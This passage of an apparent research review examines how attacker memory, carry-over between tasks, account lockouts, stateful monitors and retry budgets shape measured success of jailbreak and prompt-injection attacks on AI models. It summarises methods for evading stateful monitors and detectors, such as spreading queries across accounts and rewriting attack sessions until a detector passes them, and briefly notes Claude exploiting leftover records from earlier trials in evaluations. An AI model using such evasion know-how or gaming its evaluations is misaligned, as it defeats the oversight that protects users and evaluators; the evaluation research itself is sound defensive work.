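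**Refusals in the target's context.** There is clearer evidence that removing failed exchanges helps the attacker. R³ fell from 51.1% to 35.6% when failed exchanges stayed in the conversation, and the attackers tested by Jain and colleagues won 17 of 54 campaigns instead of 31 when the defender kept the exchange. However, this probably does not explain Google DeepMind's result. Its procedure was modelled on PAIR, in which the target answers every prompt from scratch and never sees its earlier refusals.

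**The attacker's capability.** Stronger models generally make better attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) gave several models the same fixed collection of strategies, and those better at exploiting software flaws tended to succeed more often. That does not mean stronger models gain more from memory. In *Agent Against Agent*, which also kept lessons from other tasks, the full memory system raised average success by 19.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by 17.8% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Old Mistral models benefited in R³, while Kramár and colleagues saw no benefit with an attacker that was probably much stronger. (Their one-attempt version used Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

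A short retry budget can limit the value of memory, because an attacker can apply a lesson only if it has attempts left. The growing lead in the OpenAI test supports this, but short budgets cannot be the main reason the studies disagree. The attacker in *CoER* did better with history in only three attempts, while the one tested by Kramár and colleagues still did worse with history after ten.

**The strength of the memoryless attacker** is the explanation that best fits the opposing results. In the test by Kramár and colleagues, the attacker had a 20% success rate on the first attempt, so repetition alone could achieve a great deal. In the test by Jain and colleagues, attempts without memory failed 540 times in a row, so almost any useful lesson would have given the attacker with memory a large lead.

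Memory can add little to overall success when an attacker would probably succeed without it. Suppose memory raises an attacker's chance of success on each attempt after the first from 20% to 40%. Over ten attempts, its overall chance of success rises from 89% to 99%. If memory instead raises the chance per attempt from 0.3% to 3%, the overall chance rises from 3% to 24%. The second gain is about twice as large in percentage points, even though each later attempt is still far less likely to succeed.

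This can explain why memory adds little, but not why the adaptive attacker did worse than fresh starts. The history must have lowered the chance of success on later attempts. For example, if that chance fell from 20% to 15% after the first failure, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 81% of the time instead of 89%. An attacker that can consult its history and also abandon a line of attack to start fresh might avoid that loss, but none of these experiments compares such an attacker with one that only makes independent attempts.

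## What changes when lessons carry over from one task to the next?

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker lost its memory at the end of each campaign. A real attacker who gets past a safeguard once will probably try the same idea on the next goal. Using lessons from one task or target to attack another is called *carry-over*. It is a separate modelling choice from memory within a campaign, and its effect can be large. In a test that Google DeepMind published in November 2026, 35 of 100 scenarios withstood 150 attempts by an attacker that could remember only its work on the current scenario. Only 5 withstood the same attacker when it could also save what had worked on earlier scenarios.

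### Reset rules

The reset rule determines how far lessons can carry over. An evaluator can erase the attacker's memory at different points:

- After every attempt: the attacker is memoryless, as in the control experiment by Jain and colleagues.
- After every task: the attacker can learn from earlier attempts at a goal but starts the next goal with nothing. The CAPTCHA solver with session memory worked this way.
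- When the target changes: the attacker keeps lessons from all earlier tasks against the same target.
- Never: the attacker also keeps lessons from other targets.

An evaluator can also *freeze* the memory, so the attacker can read it but not add to it. Two tests with the same reset rule can therefore differ in what the memory contains at the start and whether it grows during the test.

The usual advice for ordinary tests of AI agents is to start every trial in a clean environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends this because leftover files can inflate scores and make trials depend on one another. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from previous trials. Three common prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo, VWA-Adv and WASP, also keep no attack knowledge between tasks, according to a comparison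 in *SIR* (2026), which proposes a self-improving attacker.

Testing each task separately makes results easier to interpret, but it leaves out what a persistent attacker would learn from earlier tasks. *AgentStream* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from a series of ordinary tasks, tests more than one scope of memory. In one setting, lessons carry over only within a set of tasks. In another, a single agent works through all the sets in a fixed order and keeps everything it has learned.

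### Google DeepMind's agent swarm

The attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* is a group of 16 cooperating AI agents. In each of the 100 scenarios, the defending model uses software tools to carry out a user's request, and the attacker can insert text into the last tool's response. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the model record particular blood-pressure and heart-rate readings in a health tracker.

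The researchers chose harmless goals to test only whether a model follows instructions that did not come from its user. A model that would otherwise follow an inserted instruction may refuse it because the action is obviously dangerous.

An attempt is one inserted text and the model's next response. It scores zero if the model calls no tool or the wrong one, 0.4 if the model calls the right one, and up to 0.6 more for the correct details. Only a score above 0.99 counts as a success, but the attacker can see from the partial scores when it is getting close.

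For each scenario, the program starts a campaign with eight teams of two agents. Each agent may make up to 20 attempts, so a campaign has at most 320, and it ends as soon as any agent succeeds. The agents' memory during a campaign consists of notes they post for their own team, summaries of other teams' notes, and the highest-scoring texts so far.

Lessons pass between scenarios through a database of strategies. Each entry describes a strategy and lists texts that succeeded with it. At the start of a campaign, every team receives one strategy, which it may abandon. If the campaign succeeds with a text that matches no existing entry, a language model writes a new entry for it.

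The researchers report an *attack resistance rate* (ARR@k), the share of scenarios that withstand the first k attempts. They mostly use k = 150, or about nine attempts per agent.

The experiment compared three versions of the database. In all three, the defender was Gemini 3.8 Flash and the agents could share notes.

| Attacker | Empty database, frozen | Prepared database, frozen | Empty at the start, updated during the test |
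|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

*Share of scenarios that withstood 150 attempts*

The researchers filled the prepared database by running the attack repeatedly against an older Gemini model. The database helped the weaker attacker break 18 more scenarios but made almost no difference to Gemini 4 Argon. Argon may have been able to produce those strategies without the database. The strategies may also have worked better against the older model, since saved attacks often fail against other models.

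Updating the database during the test helped both attackers, probably because the new entries described strategies that had just worked on the current target. However, no condition started with the prepared database and then updated it, and none used a frozen database built against the current target. The test therefore cannot separate the benefit of relevant strategies from that of continued learning.

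Letting the database update lowered resistance by 30 percentage points for each attacker, compared with keeping it empty and frozen. Gemini 3.8 Flash's successes more than quadrupled, from 9 to 39, while Argon's failures fell by a factor of seven, from 35 to 5. Whether Argon, the stronger attacker, benefited more from carry-over depends on whether one compares the relative change in successes or in failures.

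For Argon, carrying lessons over between tasks lowered resistance more than doubling the budget did. With the prepared frozen database, resistance fell from 34% at 150 attempts to 10% at the full 320. With the updated database, it was already 5% at 150 attempts.

Argon must also have learned quickly. If easy and hard scenarios were evenly mixed, an attacker with nothing useful in its database would have failed on about 35% of them. At that rate, it would have failed on about seven of the first 20 scenarios, but Argon failed on only five in the whole test. The researchers don't give the order of the scenarios or a breakdown of results by position in the sequence, which would show the speed of learning directly.

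Small differences in these results mean little. The same paper gives two resistance rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash, 11% in one table and 17% in another, under what appear to be the same settings. The 12-point gap between the prepared and updated databases for Gemini 3.8 Flash could be partly noise. The drop from 35% to 5% for Argon is much too large to be explained by noise.

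### The capability of the attacker

The attacking model mattered as much as the database. With the prepared database frozen, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 73–77% of scenarios when the attacker was one of three Gemini Flash models, and in 34% when it was Argon.

As a defender, Argon withstood all three Flash attackers in every scenario, so a test with only those attackers would have made it look completely secure. When Argon attacked itself, its resistance fell to 87% after 150 attempts and 66% after 320. Three open-weight models defending against Argon were each down to 1% resistance by the end of the budget.

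Argon also made better use of the shared memory than weaker attackers did. After trying the strategies it had received, it looked up the best results more often, and its agents moved to promising ideas sooner. A stronger model can therefore gain more from the same records, although Argon was also better at writing the attacks.

The researchers measured these rates after switching off the safety classifiers and other external defences that usually protect the Gemini models. They left those defences on in a separate AgentDojo test, where a version of the attack using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts each. The attacker, tasks and budget all differed between the two tests, so the lower success rate does not show how much the defences helped.

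### Separating practice from the test

Freezing the database stops the attacker from learning during a test, but the database can still contain knowledge of that test. Google DeepMind's researchers say they filled theirs by running the evaluation several times, and they mention no separate practice scenarios. Some stored texts may therefore have come from scenarios the attacker later faced, though from attacks on an older model.

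*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more carefully. Its attacker chooses from a pool of 200 jailbreak strategies, which the team collected and refined before the test. A strategy entered the pool only if it succeeded at least 80% of the time against a small open-weight model, on requests that did not appear in the final test. The team then fixed the pool and tested the attacker on HarmBench and a similar list, AdvBench, with at most 60 queries per request.

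The pool of strategies is fixed, but the attacker still learns which ones to combine. After a failure, it adds another strategy to the current prompt, using a table of preferences to choose. Each of the 200 options starts with a 0.5% chance of being chosen. Under the published update rule, one success raises that combination's chance to about 9.5%, while a failure barely changes it. The attacker keeps this table from one request to the next, and the evaluators reset it whenever the target or the list of requests changes.

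The rival attacks ran through the requests in the same order, could keep their own memories, and followed the same reset rule. This makes the comparison fairer than if only one attacker could learn across tasks. On HarmBench, the new attack succeeded on 78.2% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 36.2% for the best rival.

That gap reflects more than carry-over. Success against the same model fell to 65.0% when the researchers removed the learned choice of strategies, and to 52.0% when they removed outside sources from the preparation of the pool. Preparation before the test thus had at least as large an effect as learning which strategies to combine during it, but the limit of 60 queries covers none of that preparation.

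Another jailbreak study, *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), allows more learning during the test. It shuffles the AdvBench requests, using 100 for practice and another 300 for the test. Its attacker, MemoAttack, stores reusable "skills" with a record of how often each has helped. During the test, it continues to add and revise skills and to retire those that stop working.

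MemoAttack could make up to 80 attempts per goal. Against the open-weight model Qwen3.5, it succeeded on 140 of 150 goals (93.3%) with its attack memory and 108 (72.0%) without it. A version that kept the memory but selected skills at random succeeded on 78.7%, so most of the benefit depended on choosing the right skill.

The version without memory lacked both the lessons from practice and those from earlier test goals, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Testing a third version, with the practice memory frozen at the start of the test, would separate them. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) freezes memory in a similar way for attacks on AI agents. The attacker learns from feedback during a discovery phase. The evaluators then freeze what it has learned and allow one attack on each new case, which measures how well the lessons transfer without further search.

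### Task order and independence

Once lessons carry over, the order of the tasks can change the result. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at task A. Its chance at task B is normally 10%, but rises to 60% if it has already succeeded at A. It learns nothing from B that helps with A.

If A comes first, the chance of succeeding at B is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%, and the average success rate over both tasks is 42.5%. If B comes first, the average is 30%. The attacker, target and per-task budget are the same in both cases.

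Tests of ordinary agents show that task order can reverse a conclusion about whether memory helps. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents that save lessons from each task. On one benchmark, an agent with memory did 1.5 percentage points better than the same agent without it when the tasks came in their default order. When the tasks were shuffled, it did 4.5 points worse. The default order began with easier tasks, which probably gave the agent better early lessons. The 1.5-point gain was small enough to be chance, but the losses in the shuffled orders were larger.

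The order of tasks can also change which method appears best. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the order of five learning tasks. One self-improvement method ranked first in the original order, another in the reverse order and a third in another order. Giving every attacker the same order, as in *DARWIN*, is therefore not enough to make a ranking reliable, because that order may suit one attacker's way of learning.

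Carry-over also means the tasks are no longer independent. The lesson from one lucky success can lead to many later ones, and a bad lesson can spread the same way. In one of the tests by Ye and colleagues, a map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated a travel distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. This occasionally gave the right answer. The agent saved the method and reused it on later tasks, and the earlier the method entered the memory, the more often the agent used it.

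Results also tended to vary more between repeated runs when the agents had memory. The spread increased in 17 of 24 comparisons, although each comparison used only three runs. Standard confidence intervals can therefore be too narrow. They treat each task as independent evidence, but a series of tasks that share one growing memory is closer to a single long campaign.

The 5% resistance in the swarm test therefore comes from a single run of one learning process, and another order or another run might have given a noticeably different figure. Ye and colleagues recommend repeating the whole sequence several times and randomising the order. If the attacker carries lessons over between tasks, each repetition should begin with the same initial memory, otherwise the second run would benefit from the first.

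### Charging practice to the budget

A limit on attempts per task says nothing about attempts made before the test. If an attacker makes P practice attempts and then attacks n tasks with up to k attempts each, its full budget per task is

k + P/n

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success without practice and a 3% chance after 3,000 practice attempts. With 60 attempts per task, the basic retry formula gives success rates of 70% without practice and 84% with it. Both cases have the same number of attempts during the test, but the comparison leaves out the 3,000 practice attempts.

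The table gives the attacker without practice the same total number of attempts.

| Tasks attacked | Practice charged to each task | Total attempts per task | Success with practice (60 test attempts) | Success without practice (all attempts used in the test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 360 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 30 | 90 | 84% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 63 | 84% | 72% |

For ten tasks, the attacker would have done better to use the practice attempts on the tasks themselves. For 100, the two approaches do equally well, and for 1,000, practice is clearly worthwhile. The example assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that a practice attempt uses the same resources as an attempt on the real target.

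MemoAttack provides a real case, in which Zhang and colleagues recorded 1,145 attempts during the practice phase. In the test on 150 goals, the attacker then used an average of 16.6 attempts per goal, compared with 40.7 without memory. At a saving of about 24 attempts per goal, it would take roughly 48 goals to make up for the attempts used in practice. Even with practice included, the attacker needed about 26 attempts per success over the 150 goals, compared with about 57 without memory. For an attacker with a single goal, however, practice alone would take 14 times the 80-attempt limit.

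In a longer run, practice accounted for 54% of all attempts after 50 goals and 17% after 400. The average number of attempts per goal, measured over the latest 50 goals, fell from 19.7 at the start to 10.9 at the end. The attacker probably became more efficient as it learned, but the researchers did not run a version without memory through the same sequence, so the later goals may have been easier. The run used 100 more goals than the 300 they had reserved for formal tests, and they do not explain where the extra ones came from.

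Sharing one budget across tasks avoids part of the accounting problem. Wallace and colleagues let OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, move between ten data-theft scenarios, carry lessons from one to another and decide which to attack next. They plotted the number of successes against all the tokens used in the run, and repeated the run three times from independent starts. The token count therefore included any tokens GPT-Red used in one scenario to learn lessons it applied to others.

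That total still left out GPT-Red's earlier training on similar attacks, which used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The skill it gained is stored in its weights, so erasing its notes between tasks does not remove that skill. A count of attempts on the target can also miss practice in a simulation. Before attacking an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red tried many messages on a simulated version. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

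How much practice to count as part of an attacker's effort depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. Someone developing an attack from scratch has to do all the practice, while someone who downloads a finished collection of strategies does almost none. Qi and colleagues have released their pool of 200 strategies, so later attackers can use it without repeating the work of building it.

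## What changes when the defender keeps records and limits attempts?

Most of the tests described so far let the attacker, but not the defender, keep records. Real services often keep them. A website may count failed logins on an account, and an AI company may compare requests from all its users. Such records can lower the chance that later attempts succeed, or end the campaign, so an evaluator has to specify what the records cover.

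| Reach of the record | What the defender can do | How an evaluator can simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Judge each attempt on its content alone | Restore the target to the same state before every attempt |
| The current conversation | Grow suspicious after an odd request | Keep the exchange in the target's context until the campaign ends |
| One account | Slow, lock or ban the account | Count failures per account, apply the service's limits and charge the attacker for each new account |
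| All traffic | Reject requests that resemble earlier ones from any account | Mix the attack into a large volume of harmless traffic and count false alarms |

In the larger memory test by Jain and colleagues, attackers had less success when the defender kept a record of even one conversation. A wider record can expose attackers that a narrower one misses, such as those who open a new chat after each failure, but it also includes more harmless activity that the defender may mistake for an attack.

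### Shared context in an email challenge

Shared context can also distort a test when the evaluator includes it unintentionally. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes a public challenge to make Fiu, an AI email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, reveal the contents of a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked.

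At first, Fiu processed emails in batches. When a batch began with obvious attacks, Fiu became more likely to treat later emails as attacks too, so a subtle attack could fail because of the obvious ones before it. An assistant in ordinary use would rarely receive so many attacks together, so the batches probably made Fiu look safer than it was. Irarrázaval later gave each email a fresh context.

Around the 500th email, the assistant also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. If an assistant loads such a note at the start of every task, a fresh context does not make the attempts independent, so the evaluator must reset the memory too. Google, the mail provider, added an unplanned defence when its fraud detection suspended the mailbox after thousands of incoming emails and rapid automated access. Reinstating the mailbox took three days.

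The challenge's 6,000 failed attempts are weak evidence about an attacker that learns from replies, because senders got almost no feedback. Fiu had instructions not to answer emails, since answering them all would have cost too much. Senders also averaged only about three emails each. Irarrázaval considers a back-and-forth exchange of 20 emails more dangerous than 20 single attempts. In tests by Jain and colleagues, where attackers could read every reply, the same model often revealed a password, although the task was different.

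### Limits on failed logins

The most familiar use of an account record is a limit on failed logins. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, allows at most 100 consecutive failures for one authenticator on one account. An authenticator is whatever the user logs in with, such as a password or a device that generates codes. The service must disable an authenticator that reaches the limit, and the user then has to link it to the account again.

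NIST chose a limit of 100 guesses to balance the chance of a correct guess against the need for account recovery. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A lower limit would reduce that chance but lock out more legitimate users who mistype. Agencies may set a lower limit. NIST sets the maximum at 10 for a PIN that unlocks an authenticator on the user's own device.

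An attacker can also lock the owner out of an account by deliberately failing to log in. To make this less likely, the guidelines suggest a bot challenge before each login, or a check of signals such as the user's IP address, location and timing. They also suggest a wait that grows as the account approaches its limit on attempts, for example from 30 seconds to an hour. Attackers are then limited by time as well as by the number of attempts. With a 30-second wait after every failure, 100 attempts take about 50 minutes, and with a one-hour wait they take more than four days.

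The service should reset its count of failed attempts after a successful login, so the limit applies to consecutive failures, not to an attacker's total guesses. An evaluator who simulates a lockout needs to include this reset rule as well as the limit.

A limit of 100 attempts suits secrets that are very hard to guess, but it would barely hinder an AI attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt. Such an attack would succeed within the limit 87% of the time.

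### Accounts multiplied by attempts

Login limits count failures on the account under attack, so an attacker gains no extra guesses at that account by opening others. An AI service may lack this advantage, because someone who wants a chatbot to answer a forbidden request can use any account. The service then counts failures on the attacker's own accounts, which the attacker can replace.

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the service locks an account after five failures. With one account, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%. With 50 accounts that the service cannot link to each other, the attacker has 250 attempts and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98^250 = 99.4%. The retry budget is the number of accounts multiplied by the attempts allowed on each.

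Linking accounts reduces that budget. If the service sorted the 50 accounts into five groups of ten and locked each group after five failures in total, the attacker would have 25 attempts and a 40% chance of success. If it linked all 50, the chance would fall back to 9.6%.

The cost of a new account belongs in the model too. If each attempt costs c, each account costs a, and the service locks an account after k failures, the average cost of a success is

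c/p + a / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

The first term is the cost of attempts, as in the basic retry model. The second is the price of an account divided by the chance that the attacker succeeds with one account. The table uses p = 2% and a cost of 10 cents per attempt, and assumes that the attacker can keep buying accounts until it succeeds.

| Failures before lockout | Success per account | Average accounts per success | Cost per success, free accounts | Cost per success, $5 accounts |
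|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50 | $5 | $255 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10.4 | $5 | $57 |
| 20 | 33% | 3.0 | $5 | $20 |
| 100 | 87% | 1.2 | $5 | $11 |

If accounts are free, a tighter lockout may slow the attack but adds no cost. If each account costs $5, a success costs the attacker about five times as much with a lockout after five failures as with a lockout after 100.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) makes the same point about its own defence, which assumes that the service can recognise a user across sessions. An attacker could switch accounts, so the paper suggests making disposable identities harder to obtain, for instance through stronger identity or payment checks. It also cites Anthropic's report on an AI-run espionage campaign, which the company disrupted partly by banning accounts. That report suggests bans can help, but because it did not specify how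 the attackers divided their activity among identities, we can't tell from it how well bans work against an attacker with many accounts.

### Query-tracking defences for image classifiers

Researchers in image classification tested records of this kind several years before they became common in work on language models. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly. An attacker who can't see the classifier's internals usually submits many nearly identical versions and uses each answer to choose the next change. Each picture may look harmless on its own, but ordinary users rarely send such a series.

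*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of the pictures each account submits. The system would compare each new picture with the 50 most similar ones in that history and ban the account if, on average, they were too close to the new one. The team set the threshold so that a random stream of training pictures would trigger it 0.1% of the time.

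They measured the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding, and assumed each account had some cost. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377. The most effective attack designed with the defence in mind succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much money or time an attacker would need to use a single account and never trigger a ban. If the service stored the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could send enough unrelated pictures to push the old ones out of the record. This would raise the cost of the best attack from about $20 to about $1,500 at the prices of the time. If the service instead kept each query for 100 hours, waiting for the record to clear would make the attack take over a year.

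An attacker with many accounts avoids much of that burden. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore kept one record for all accounts. It stored a compact fingerprint of each picture and rejected any new picture whose fingerprint overlapped too much with an earlier one. It detected most attacks within two to six queries. Attackers who persisted after detection had a success rate of 0%, compared with 78–100% against the account-based defence. To limit storage, the service would erase the record every day or two.

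These results did not hold up against stronger attacks. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four such defences with six attacks adapted to use the defence's reactions. An attacker can infer from a rejection or ban that a query was too similar to earlier ones, and so learn how much to vary its queries to avoid detection while still making progress. The best of the adapted attacks raised success rates from near zero to almost 100%, and the extra queries cost only $1–18.

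Attackers did not need that adaptation to beat the account-based system from 2019. Feng and colleagues report that standard attacks succeeded against it with 2 to 21 accounts. The system needed about 50 similar queries before it could ban an account, so an attack that took 1,063 queries used about 21 accounts. The standard attacks in 2019 lost accounts at almost the same rate, one every 51 queries, but needed far more queries in total. Some of the later tests also gave the attacker an easier goal. If a defence is measured by the number of accounts an attacker needs, it can therefore weaken when attacks become more efficient, even if its detector works as well as before.

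Chen and colleagues foresaw that bans could leak information, and suggested delaying them so that attackers could not tell which query had caused one. The delay gives the attacker some more queries. Under one schedule they considered, their best attack would have needed 88 accounts instead of 97. An evaluator who simulates bans must specify their timing and what the attacker sees, since both affect the result.

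False alarms are still a problem for image services. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that similarity checks may flag harmless pictures that naturally resemble each other, such as stills from a security camera.

### Records of all traffic to a language model

The same idea is harder to apply to language models because an attacker can reword a request freely and many harmless users ask similar questions. A defender must therefore judge whether requests have similar meanings and whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

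Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor to catch attackers who split a harmful task among accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. It gives every request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all users. If a group accumulates enough suspicious evidence, a language model examines the related conversations together. The monitor seldom needs this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

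To simulate a busy service, the team mixed each attack's conversations at random with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. They measured the share of attacks detected, the share of harmless conversations refused, and the number of steps the attacker took before detection. The monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than one that read a single conversation at a time, but this advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. A test with little background traffic would have overstated the benefit of keeping records.

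Those attacks split one task into parts rather than retrying the same attempt. However, in two months of testing by people who knew the monitor's design, Brown and colleagues found that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same text across accounts.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this monitor against attackers that retry. The attacker learned only whether the defence had blocked each query, and could spread its queries over any number of accounts. Once a group of similar queries contained five queries, a language model judged the group as a whole. If the model judged the group harmful, the defence blocked every later query that fell into it.

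The team tested attacks on 35 harmful requests. BPJ, an attack that searches using only block-or-allow answers, succeeded on 77% of them against a classifier that kept no record and on none against the monitor, which kept one. For a version of the PAIR refinement method, success fell from 80% to 9%. The record stopped most of these attacks because they sent many similar queries. Once the defence had blocked the group of similar queries, every answer was a block, so the search could learn nothing more from the answers.

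Attackers who adapted to the monitor reached success rates of 97–100%. Sabolić and colleagues aimed these attacks at the defence's ability to group an attack's queries together and to recognise the group as harmful. A further attack was meant to make the defence block ordinary users, much as deliberate login failures can lock out an account's owner. Adaptive attacks had also overcome the image-classifier defences.

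The test conditions favored the adapted attacks. In one attack, the attacker knew the defender's settings for grouping queries, which the team describes as a worst case for the defender. The budget was 9,600 queries per request for PAIR and 250,000 for BPJ, and neither figure included the cost of accounts. If a service allowed 100 queries per account, the larger budget would require 2,500 accounts. The results show that this kind of monitor is not enough on its own, but they do not measure how well it would work with account limits.

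The team measured false alarms in separate runs. They first sent 20,000 harmless queries to build up the record, then mixed attack queries into further harmless traffic. The runs that produced the attack success rates contained no harmless traffic, so no single run measured both security and false alarms.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when attackers could retry and see whether each request was allowed or blocked, none of the stateful defences tested had a setting that stopped attacks without blocking too many harmless requests.

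### Attacks spread over several sessions

A defender with all the relevant records may still fail to recognise an attack in them. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced CSTM-Bench to test this. In one type of attack, an AI agent lists some files in one session and reads a settings file in another. In later sessions, it summarises the file and sends the summary outside the company. Together these requests amount to data theft, though each may look like routine work.

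The benchmark has two versions, each with 54 scenarios and about 1,100 sessions. In each version, 26 scenarios contain an attack, 14 contain only ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of approvals followed by one more request. Every scenario assigns the agent a role with written rules, which define what counts as a violation.

Three detectors used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but gave it different records. The first judged each session separately and raised an alarm if any session looked bad. The second read the full log of all sessions at once. The third read a memory of at most 50 entries, chosen by a program that ranks messages by how unusual they are.

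For the second version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the attack sessions that the single-session detector had flagged. It had up to six tries per session to get the text past the detector, and had to keep concrete details such as file paths and web addresses. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions.

| What the detector reads | Attacks caught, original text | Attacks caught, rewritten text | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on work resembling an attack |
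|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Memory of 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The single-session detector's fall from 26 to 14 follows from the design, because Opus rewrote the text until that detector accepted it. The full-log detector's decline is more informative, since the rewriting did not target it. It caught five of the 12 attacks that the single-session detector missed, but missed six that the other caught. The log never filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so lack of space cannot explain the misses. Azarafrooz attributes them partly to dilution, in which a few suspicious sessions among many that look authorised have little influence on the verdict.

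The detector with the smaller, 50-entry memory did best on the rewritten attacks. It caught seven that the full-log detector missed and missed one that the full-log detector caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the advantage is plausible but not established. The attacks were not rewritten to target the 50-entry memory, and the history of query-tracking defences suggests that an attacker who adapted to it would evade detection more often.

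Azarafrooz describes the figures as directional because the samples are small, the sessions are synthetic and all the models come from one company. The catch rates are also little evidence of whether a detector would act in time. The full-log detector produced a result only after the last session, when the data in a real attack might already have left the company.

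## How large should the retry budget be, and what should it count?

Lockouts and bans limit how often a real attacker can try, but most tests of AI models simulate neither, so the evaluator has to choose a cap on attempts. The caps in the studies described so far range from three attempts at a CAPTCHA to 250,000 queries per request against a traffic monitor. A larger cap raises the final success rate and can also change how much a defence appears to help.

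### Sixty-four attempts on a browsing agent

*BrowseSafe++*, released in October 2026, is a collection of web pages containing prompt injections, most of which were found on live websites. Seven AI models were tested as browsing agents on 1,024 of its tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. The first attempt used the original injection. After each failure, one AI model reviewed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection. The attacker could change the injection's wording, formatting and position but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

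The original injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks, depending on the target, and the adapted ones on 30.66–95.41%. The third column of the table below is calculated by applying the basic retry formula to the average first-attempt success rate. It shows the highest success rate that could be expected from 64 independent repeats of the original injection.

| Target | Original injection, one attempt | Original injection, 64 repeats (calculated ceiling) | Adapted injection, up to 64 attempts |
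|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% |

For GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the adapted attack did far better than repeating the original injection could have done, so rewriting it must have helped. The adapted attack also exceeded the most that repetition could have achieved for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, but by a smaller margin. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, judging by the final figure alone, repetition may have worked about as well. Repetition would probably have fallen well short of that maximum, because some injections would fail every time, but the test had no control group that repeated the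 original.

For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the contribution of adaptation is easier to see at eight attempts than at 64. After eight attempts, the adapted attack had succeeded on 78.91% of tasks, whereas repeating the original attack eight times could have succeeded on at most about 28%, so repetition alone cannot explain the result. At 64 attempts, repetition might also have succeeded on most tasks.

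The attacker's success also depended on its goal. Some injections only had to change the agent's answer, while others had to make the agent modify something, such as a file or a message. Within 64 attempts, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 81.43% of the first kind and 28.52% of the second. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 40.57% and 7.90%. Evaluators may therefore learn little about the harder goals from a budget that is large enough for the attacker to achieve nearly all the easy ones.

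The searches also started with an initial memory and a "transfer bank" (the benchmark's term), so the 64 attempts may not include all the work behind a successful injection.

### How the cap changes the measured value of a defence

In another experiment, a detector checked each page before Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read it and replaced flagged pages with a notice. The tasks and the search procedure stayed the same.

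| Attempts allowed | Success without the detector | Success with the detector | Share of successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 10% |

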